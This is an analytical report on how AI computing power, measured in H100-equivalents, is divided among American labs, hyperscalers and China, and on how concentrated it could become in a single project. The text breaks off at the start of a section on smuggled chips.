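# How AI computing power is divided between the United States and China, and why its concentration matters in a race

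## What a share of the world's AI compute means

AI compute is the processing capacity of the chips suited to training and running AI models. These chips include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading ones. AI companies want more of these chips than they can get, and the United States has broadly restricted sales of advanced ones to China since October 2022. Each country's share of the world's chips has therefore become a common measure of where it stands in AI.

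The United States has far more compute than China, but American compute is spread across several competing AI laboratories, the cloud companies that rent chips to them, and many other firms. A developer can train its models only on the chips it has access to, so a country with less total compute could still give its largest project more than any rival project has. Whether China could do this depends on how much compute each country holds and how much of it one project can use. Both quantities are harder to estimate than the headline percentages suggest, partly because of the unit used to measure compute and partly because estimates count different chips.

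### Why AI projects consume compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well or scores well on set tasks, and each adjustment takes arithmetic across the model. Researchers try out ideas on many smaller training runs before starting a large one, and these experiments use chips whether or not the ideas work. Running a trained model is called inference. Each word or word fragment of an answer requires another pass through the parameters, with about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which needs 3.2 trillion operations per pass. Developers run inference for their customers and for themselves, such as when a model writes code for the company's own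 researchers.

The balance between these uses changes over time. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, research and training took a larger share, most of which went to experiments rather than final training runs. So a project's total compute is much greater than the amount used to train its largest model, and a developer short of chips has to choose between testing ideas and serving customers.

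### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts instead convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), which express any chip's rated speed as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database of estimated sales, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Such arithmetic uses short, imprecise numbers, which are good enough for much AI work. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them come to about 2.3 million H100e.

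The table applies the method to four chips, using sales estimates that Epoch AI produced in January 2026. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Chip | Quarter | Chips sold | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | Q1 2025 | 521,000 | 1,316,000 | 2.5 |
| Google TPU v7 | Q3 2025 | 51,000 | 119,000 | 2.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Q1 2025 | 150,000 | 115,000 | 0.77 |
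| Nvidia H20 | Q1 2025 | 362,000 | 54,000 | 0.15 |

The H20 is a chip that Nvidia heavily slowed down to sell in China under American rules. In early 2025, Nvidia sold more than twice as many H20s as Huawei sold Ascend 910Cs, but the H20s had less than half as much total rated computing power.

Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications on paper. The largest omission is memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes and the H100 has 80, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes, but each counts as one H100e. For inference, memory can matter more than arithmetic. In the 1.6-trillion-parameter example above, 20 H100s working together need about 0.05 milliseconds for the arithmetic of one pass and about 27 milliseconds to read the parameters from memory, so the processors are idle almost the whole time. Operators recover much of the lost time by handling many requests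 each time they read the parameters, but memory speed still limits them. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor and is scarce in China.

How much the omission distorts a count changes from year to year. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study, found that arithmetic speed doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and memory speed took about four. More recently, arithmetic speed has grown more slowly than a broader measure, an index of inference performance that Epoch AI introduced in November 2026 and that includes memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while compute measured by 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold, so a count in H100e alone would have missed much of the growth.

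H100e figures also leave out networking. A large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and two fleets with the same H100e can differ widely in how well their chips work together. Software is left out as well, though a chip comes near its rated speed only when programs keep it busy. Both omissions affect comparisons with China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, but only by rated speed, "which may not reflect real-world performance". H100e figures are more reliable for comparing two owners of Nvidia chips than for comparing a fleet of Nvidia chips with a fleet of Huawei's.

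### Owned, used, located and running

The same chips can be credited to different companies depending on whether an estimate measures ownership or use. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), owns Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but Anthropic, a competitor, rents all of it, around 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI therefore lists the owner and the user separately for each of the largest data centres.

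Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner. When a laboratory rents chips, it counts them under the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear because they own very little of the hardware they use. The "China" category covers chips sold to companies based in the People's Republic. The Chinese government does not necessarily own these chips, and the category excludes smuggled ones. The explorer of AI chip users, by contrast, covers the chips that five American developers use for research, training and inference, whoever owns them.

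Using customs records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the shares at 75% and 15%. That study added up about 500 large machines found in public sources, whereas the customs estimate tracks chip shipments. The two methods would probably give different results even for the same month, so the lower figure for China doesn't show that its share fell.

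The distinctions matter most for Chinese companies that use computing power abroad. If a Chinese firm rents servers in Malaysia from an American cloud company, the compute is Chinese by use, American by ownership and Malaysian by location. American export rules generally permit such rentals, with some restrictions on who the customer is and what the compute is for. Epoch AI leaves them out of its estimate of chip smuggling, which covers only hardware physically moved into China.

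Finally, a chip that has been sold may not be running yet. Nvidia and its competitors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The server then has to reach its final owner, who has to install it and find power for it. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and late that year it said weeks. The totals exclude unsold chips in the designers' own warehouses.

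Compute in operation is the closest measure of what a project has today. Ownership and location matter more for estimating what a government could gather for a national effort, because a state has the most power over companies and buildings under its own laws. A national effort here means a single state-backed project that draws on the compute of many firms.

### The world total and its growth

Chip designers had sold a total of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The range is wide because sales are growing so fast. We calculate from these figures that the designers sold two-fifths of the total in the last six months of 2025.

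Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a different total, "more than 15 million", in January 2026, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million. The January figure differs mostly because the data then available for Nvidia and Google stopped around the end of October 2025. The Stanford figure comes with the same growth rate and nearly the same description of Nvidia's share as Epoch AI's January data, so it is probably a version of the same estimate and not an independent check. Epoch AI also gives 20 million as the number of physical chips shipped by late 2025. This matches the total in H100 equivalents only by coincidence, as older and weaker chips, each worth a fraction of an H100, happen to balance newer ones worth two or more.

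These totals rest on sales estimates, most of which have 90% ranges that span roughly a factor of two. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon. It does not subtract retired chips, but they are a small part of the stock because sales are growing so fast.

Epoch AI's latest estimate, from October 2026, is that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. An estimate from January 2026, still widely repeated, put the doubling time at seven months, but it averaged growth over the whole period since 2022 and so included the 2023 surge. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between two generations of Nvidia chips.

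This rate describes new sales, while a country's share depends on the accumulated stock. The stock tripled in 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI thought spending plans implied roughly another two- to threefold increase over the year, which would put cumulative sales at 40 to 60 million H100e by the end of 2026 (a calculation). The end-of-2025 estimates are the best base for comparing countries and companies, but their absolute numbers are already well out of date.

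### Total share, concentration and project share

Three terms make the opening question precise. A country's total share is the fraction of world compute available to all the actors in that country together. Its concentration is the fraction of that compute which its largest single project can use. Multiply the two and the result is the project share, the fraction of world compute at the disposal of one project:

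project share = total share × concentration

In a hypothetical example, Country A has 60% of the world's compute, and its largest project can use a fifth of that. Country B has 20%, and its largest project can use three-quarters of its share.

| | Total share | Concentration | Project share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Country B | 20% | 75% | 15% |

Country A has three times as much compute as Country B, but the largest project in the world is in Country B. B's lead is fragile. If A's largest project could use 30% of its country's compute instead of 20%, it would have 18% of the world's compute, and B's project would need 90% of B's compute to match it. If A's project could use 40%, it would have 24% of the world's compute, which B could not match with its present chips. Even complete pooling, in which every owner of compute in B lets one project use it, would give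 that project only 20% and leave nothing for anyone else in the country. The country with more compute can always give one project a larger share than the other country can, provided that it is able and willing to pool.

The formula works only if both factors use the same kind of count. They are easy to mismatch because figures for laboratories usually cover chips in use, while figures for countries usually cover chips sold or owned. OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 were 8.5% of all compute sold by then, about 11% of what was running if installation takes one quarter, and about 14% if it takes two (calculations). The difference between the lowest and highest shares comes only from how the total is counted, and it is larger than the gap between the two projects in the example.

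## How American compute is divided between the leading lab and other companies

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle are the largest owners of data centres, and the industry calls them hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that these five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total and more than twice Meta's 2.3 million. About three-quarters of Google's compute comes from its own TPUs, while the other four rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

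Chip ownership doesn't reliably show which AI project has the most compute, because hyperscalers rent out much of what they own and use much of the rest for other products. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rents almost all its chips, but it probably used more compute than any other AI developer at the end of 2025. This report therefore calls it the leading lab, though the developer with the most compute may not have the best model.

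### How much compute each laboratory uses

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for five American developers. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of hyperscalers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are independent, and SpaceXAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. The table gives median estimates in millions of H100e. The 2024 figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the last column is a calculation.

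| Laboratory | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.0× |

The evidence behind these rows varies widely in quality. Of the five companies, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years. It gave the figures as electrical power, with 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from power, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI rented Nvidia's chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them. An H100 with its share of the server and other equipment draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them.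 Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts per chip but counts as 2.5 H100e, so a megawatt yields about 1,200 H100e (both per-megawatt figures are calculated). The estimate therefore depends on how many of the newer chips were running by December.

The estimate also depends on whether the 1.9 GW covers only the computing equipment or whole buildings, including cooling, which would leave less power for the chips. Epoch AI puts a 90% chance on the first and 10% on the second. A separate method, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the main estimate.

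The main source for Anthropic's computing power is a rival, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver fewer H100e per megawatt than the rest of the fleet. Known sites account for part of the total. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e, and a campus in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses held another 200,000. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025 as OpenAI did, while according to the memo, it had about three-quarters as much power. Cheaper chips could explain the gap, as could a fleet that grew mostly late in the year.

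Epoch AI works out the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta from the other end, starting with what the parent company owns. Of Google's 5 million H100e, it assumes that about 69% were installed and running, or 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, its rental and business-software arm. Epoch AI then guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half, since business customers reach Google's Gemini models through the cloud, and 57% of the other half:

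3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million H100e

The published median of 1.58 million differs slightly because it comes from a simulation that varies all the inputs at once. The same method gives Meta about 1.7 million running H100e, of which its AI laboratory used roughly half, plus a small amount of rented compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that the division within each company is largely guesswork.

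SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all its compute was in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and SpaceX has described their chips in public filings. The documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000 H100e. Its model includes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running in December.

### Why first place is uncertain

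The estimated range for OpenAI's computing power falls entirely within the range for DeepMind's. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of Google's running chips that DeepMind used. The median estimate of that share is 46%, but Epoch AI considers anything from 32% to 67% plausible. By calculation, DeepMind would have matched OpenAI at 51%.

OpenAI is a better guess than Google DeepMind for the lab with the most compute, but the margin is too small to rely on, and a year earlier the median estimates put DeepMind ahead. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research alone used about 40% of Google's compute, and serving Gemini to the public could bring the total above half. But Google also needs AI chips for advertising, search, translation, maps, self-driving cars and its cloud customers.

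Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI, even though their intervals overlap too. OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025, and the two estimates share assumptions about Nvidia's chips, so an error in those assumptions would move both estimates in the same direction.

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI also leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which OpenAI neither pays for nor controls. These chips may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. The estimate for Anthropic includes the compute that cloud companies use to serve Claude, about a tenth of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it. Leaving out Microsoft's chips is probably right when comparing projects in a race, since OpenAI could not have moved them to research.

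A laboratory with many of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200, can serve more users than its H100e count suggests. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's index of inference performance, notes that Blackwell chips supplied about half of the world's rated computing power in mid-2026 but 73% of its estimated capacity for running AI agents. The index is theoretical, and in one test the newest Blackwell systems reached about half the predicted output.

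### OpenAI's share of the world total

Published shares for OpenAI can range from about 9% to 15%, depending on whether the total used is the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 or the 16 or 12 million that may have been running. The table also includes the other laboratories. All shares are calculated from the unrounded medians.

| | Of 20 million sold | Of 16 million running | Of 12 million running |
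|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.7% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 14.7% | 18.3% | 24.4% |
| All five laboratories | 31% | 38% | 51% |

Adding the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models would raise OpenAI's highest share to about 18% (a calculation).

The 51% in the last row is too high because it assumes that installation takes two quarters but doesn't apply that delay to Google's and Meta's own chips. Applying it to them lowers the five laboratories' share to 47% of the total, or about 5.6 million H100e (a calculation). This agrees with Epoch AI's judgement in May 2026 that the five together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute.

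The middle column is the most useful for comparing projects. If about 72% of the 16 million running H100e were in the United States, OpenAI's 1.74 million made up about 15% of American compute. The other two world totals give 12% or 20% (calculations). These estimates are rough and assume that nearly all the chips OpenAI used were in the United States.

### Who can take the compute away

OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*, which draws on reporting by The Information, OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own sites but found that lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease. A renter can still have a great deal of say over a data centre it doesn't own. For a planned campus in Milam County, Texas, OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank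 agreed to a compromise in which a SoftBank company builds and operates the site and OpenAI controls the design, including how the chips connect to each other.

Anthropic has rented computing power mainly from Amazon and Google, both of which have invested in it and compete with it. In October 2026, it published the terms of its contracts in its S-1, the prospectus that American companies file before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists commitments of at least $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033. Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the chips, and it can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it.

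Such contracts also tie up the supplier's chips, but they do not remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic is now leasing equipment for data centres that other companies will build and run for it, partly to depend less on its competitors.

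Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows how quickly compute can move between competitors. In May 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 alone had made up about 45% of SpaceXAI's compute and equalled nearly a quarter of Anthropic's (calculations). SpaceX could spare it because Colossus 2 was growing. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that SpaceX could also spare it because the company had trouble making the older site's mismatched chips work with its other data centres.

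SpaceX kept the right to take back the chips it leases to Anthropic. Musk said that the lease ran for 180 days, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. He had warned Anthropic that if compute became very scarce, "we might need it back at some point", according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. The companies have since enlarged the deal, which the October prospectus puts at up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that the earliest possible exit has moved from November 2026 to April 2027 for one part of the deal and the end of May for the other. Anthropic can therefore count on these chips for several months, but after that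 a competitor can withdraw them within three months.

Google also rents compute from SpaceX, although it owns more AI compute than any other company. Its deal covers 110,000 chips, probably about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October 2026. That works out at about $4.50 per H100e per hour, around three times what Epoch AI assumes Meta paid under long contracts in 2025. At Google's price, Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would rent more than 900,000 H100e, though the two deals may well price chips differently.

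DeepMind and Meta's laboratory have no such contracts for most of their compute, because their parent companies can reassign it. They could gain compute if Google or Meta decided to put all its compute into one model, or lose it if advertising or cloud rental paid better.

### What uses the rest

The five labs used about 6 million of the 16 million H100e that were probably running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI does not try to account for all of the other 10 million, but its estimates for Google and Meta cover some of them.

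One large use is recommender systems, the models that choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Many now use the transformer, the same basic design as language models, and need thousands of chips to train. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, which includes these systems. On Epoch AI's median assumptions, Meta's core business and Google's internal uses outside DeepMind together used about 1.6 million H100e, or a tenth of the world's running compute (a calculation). Both companies credit AI with recent growth in advertising, so they would lose money by giving up these chips.

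Google Cloud used perhaps another 1.1 million H100e for purposes other than DeepMind's models (a calculation). It rented some of this to Anthropic, so that part is already in the five laboratories' total. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also rent chips to many customers. About 7.5 million H100e, nearly half of the world's running compute, are left after subtracting the five laboratories' compute, the advertising and other internal uses, and the small part of the remainder that Chinese companies own (a calculation). The likely users include smaller AI developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI teams, and makers of systems for images, video, biology and robotics.

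Most American compute outside the leading lab is already in use, often under long contracts, and there is no large idle reserve. The leading lab can get some of the compute already in use by paying more, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

### How fast the leaders' share is growing

The five laboratories' combined compute grew 4.2-fold in 2025 (a calculation), while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI illustrates what happens if such a difference lasts. Suppose that two laboratories hold 20% of the world's compute, which is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share grows by a third each year:

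share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The leading lab's share of American compute doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. By calculation, it would reach 100% in under six years, so the difference in growth rates cannot last longer than that.

How soon the two laboratories' share doubles depends heavily on how fast their computing power and the world's stock grow. Measured by rated speed, the world's stock grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If that pace continued and the laboratories' computing power still quadrupled every year, their share would double in about 1.6 years. If their computing power only tripled every year, the doubling would take almost five years (calculations).

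Spending is the best guide to how compute was divided in 2026. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put its spending for all of 2026 at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 total, in testimony that Epoch AI cites.

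Capacity figures for late 2026 are scarcer, and many describe contracts rather than running chips. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* covers capacity that OpenAI had contracted by April 2026, which was several times what it was running four months earlier. OpenAI has since signed more contracts. For example, Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported the lease of a 10 GW campus in August, and Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported a deal in November for 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years. Neither deal shows how much capacity OpenAI is running now.

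In the spring, some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to each have 5 to 6 GW running by the end of 2026. If all the capacity they added were as efficient as Nvidia's GB200, each lab would have roughly 5.5 to 6.8 million H100e. At the middle of each range, the two together would use about a quarter of all compute sold by then, up from 15% a year earlier (calculations).

This forecast looks high for Anthropic. At $1.50 to $2 per H100e-hour, $10 billion a quarter works out to about 2.3 to 3 million rented H100e, and fewer at the prices SpaceX charges. To reach it, Anthropic would have had to roughly double its compute in the last months of the year. The SpaceX and Microsoft contracts add capacity in November and December, but Anthropic was planning only 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027, according to an OpenAI memo described in Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually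 Kind of Sad*.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects much faster consolidation. He forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He expects them to be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. Because new chips do three to five times as much work per watt, he argues, recent additions would soon outweigh all older capacity. His reasoning about new chips is sound, but taking half of the additions can raise the two companies' share only to half of the total. To reach a majority, they would also have to take more than half of what the industry builds in 2028.

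### What could slow the leaders down

Money is one constraint on the leading laboratories' growth. They pay for that growth partly from revenue, which has kept up so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts the combined annual rate for OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The hyperscalers that rent them computing power are under more strain. *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that the five hyperscalers invested $230 billion of capital in the third quarter, 118% more than a year earlier, and that all of them except Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in. Epoch AI's illustration assumed investment growth of about 70% a year. If the faster pace lasts, the world's total compute will grow faster too, and the leaders' share will rise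 more slowly even as their own compute increases.

Electricity is another constraint. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, the wait to connect a data centre to the grid in Northern Virginia has grown from two years to as many as seven, and makers of the large gas turbines used in power stations have quoted delays of up to seven years. The developer of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, bought smaller turbines derived from jet engines instead. These shortages affect every company that builds data centres, so they slow the leaders' growth without necessarily reducing their share.

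While others hold most of the world's compute, a leading laboratory can grow faster than the industry by outbidding them. Once the leading laboratories hold most of it, they can grow only as fast as chip makers and data center builders add capacity. Epoch AI estimates that quadrupling their compute every year would then require the world's investment in AI infrastructure to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

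## How much compute China has and where it comes from

At the end of 2025, AI chips in China had a combined rated speed of about 1.8 to 2.0 million H100e, or 9% to 10% of all compute sold worldwide (calculated from the estimates below). That was only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using at the time. Chinese companies also rented perhaps another million H100e in other countries.

China gets its compute in four ways. Foreign companies sell it chips legally, Chinese companies make their own, smugglers bring in chips that American rules forbid, and cloud companies rent it chips located abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, is the most complete count of all four. Its estimate is 2.8 million H100e in total, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

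### Why published shares run from 5% to 15%

The lowest published estimate of China's share comes from counting chips by owner. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers owned. The count leaves out smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese makers, and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

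Counting by location roughly doubles China's share, to 10% in Epoch AI's customs-based estimate (against 72% for the United States). Customs records probably capture some smuggled chips, because smugglers have to hide a shipment from the exporting country but have less reason to hide it from China, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

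The 11.5% figure uses Epoch AI's ownership data but measures electrical power instead of rated speed. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about Europe's future in AI, notes that power overstates China's share because Chinese hardware is less efficient. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e for Nvidia's GB200 (both per-H100e figures are calculations).

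The highest figure, 15%, comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a survey by Pilz and colleagues that covers only large machines found in public sources. The figure dates from early 2025, and the world's stock of compute tripled that year. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on such clusters, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. China's share could still be below 15%, because such a survey misses American machines too.

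| Estimate | China's share | Date | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by owner | Just over 5% | End of 2025 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies bought | Smuggled chips, smaller Chinese makers, rentals abroad |
| Epoch AI, by location | About 10% | Added since 2022 | Chips that ended up in China, including Chinese-made ones | Rentals abroad, smuggled chips missing from trade records |
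| Europe 2031 | 11.5% | Early 2026 | Epoch AI's ownership data, measured in power | The same as the first row |
| ChinaTalk | 14% (a calculation) | End of 2025 | Chips in China, including smuggled ones, plus rentals abroad | Chip makers that publish no specifications |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 15% | Early 2025 | Large machines located in China | Machines with no public trace, rentals abroad |

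Most of the gap between 5% and 10% disappears when both estimates count the same chips. Epoch AI's ownership figure is a little over 1 million H100e. Adding its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e and about 200,000 from smaller Chinese chip makers gives roughly 1.9 million, or 9% to 10% of the world total. The match is partly luck, because the customs-based estimate covers a different period and may miss some smuggled chips. But 10% is still a much better figure than 5% for the compute inside China.

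### Legal imports

American export rules have changed several times since 2022, and each time Nvidia designed a new chip for the Chinese market. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. In October 2023 the United States banned those too and set much stricter limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia then produced the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has a lot of memory bandwidth.

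H20 sales stopped in April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence for them. The United States lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that the company's special chips for China made up about 15% of its AI chip sales while they were legal to sell.

The table gives ChinaTalk's estimates, rounded to the nearest thousand, of the chips that China bought legally or made domestically. The estimates for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei draw largely on Epoch AI's data.

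| Chip | Main period of sale | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD chips | Various | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | From 2024 | 600,000 | 202,000 |
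| Huawei Ascend 910C | From 2024 | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Nine other Chinese makers | Various | 1,195,000 | 204,000 |

Legal imports come to about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. This is the most reliable estimate among the four channels because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The A100 count is the least certain part because Nvidia sold the chip worldwide before the controls, so ChinaTalk had to estimate how many went to China. The total excludes the H200s that Chinese companies have ordered more recently.

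The H20 accounts for nearly half of China's legal imports in H100e (a calculation), and it is also the chip for which H100e is the least suitable measure. ChinaTalk argues that an H20 is more useful than an H100 for inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's total for inference would rise by about 1.3 million H100e (a calculation). A unit based on memory would also raise the figures for many newer American chips, so China's share would rise by less than this increase suggests.

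### Chinese-made chips

Chinese companies had made chips equivalent to about 904,000 H100e by the end of 2025, according to ChinaTalk, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of this (a calculation). The next largest maker, Alibaba's chip company T-Head, had sold about 470,000 chips, but these were slow and added up to only about 70,000 H100e. Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin had each sold between 160,000 and 200,000 chips.

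The range is wide partly because sales figures are uncertain and partly because the chips' specifications are in doubt, especially Huawei's. A chip needs good software to come near its rated speed, and Nvidia's CUDA is the industry standard. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. It predicts that for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. A project that uses Huawei chips would therefore probably get less computing done per H100e, and its engineers would spend more time dealing with faults.

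There is little public evidence on how large the loss is. ChinaTalk calls the quality of Huawei's chips and software an open question until someone tests them independently alongside other clouds. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's model-sharing platform in May 2026. It found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu AI, whose documentation disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Others may train on them without disclosing it, as press reports have widely said DeepSeek does.

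Some Chinese companies claim much more. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim and several others. If it is true, large training runs on Chinese chips are possible, but they may still be inefficient. If Huawei's chips did only half as much useful work per rated operation as Nvidia's, the effective compute in China would be about 350,000 H100e less than the rated total (a calculation).

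### Smuggled chips
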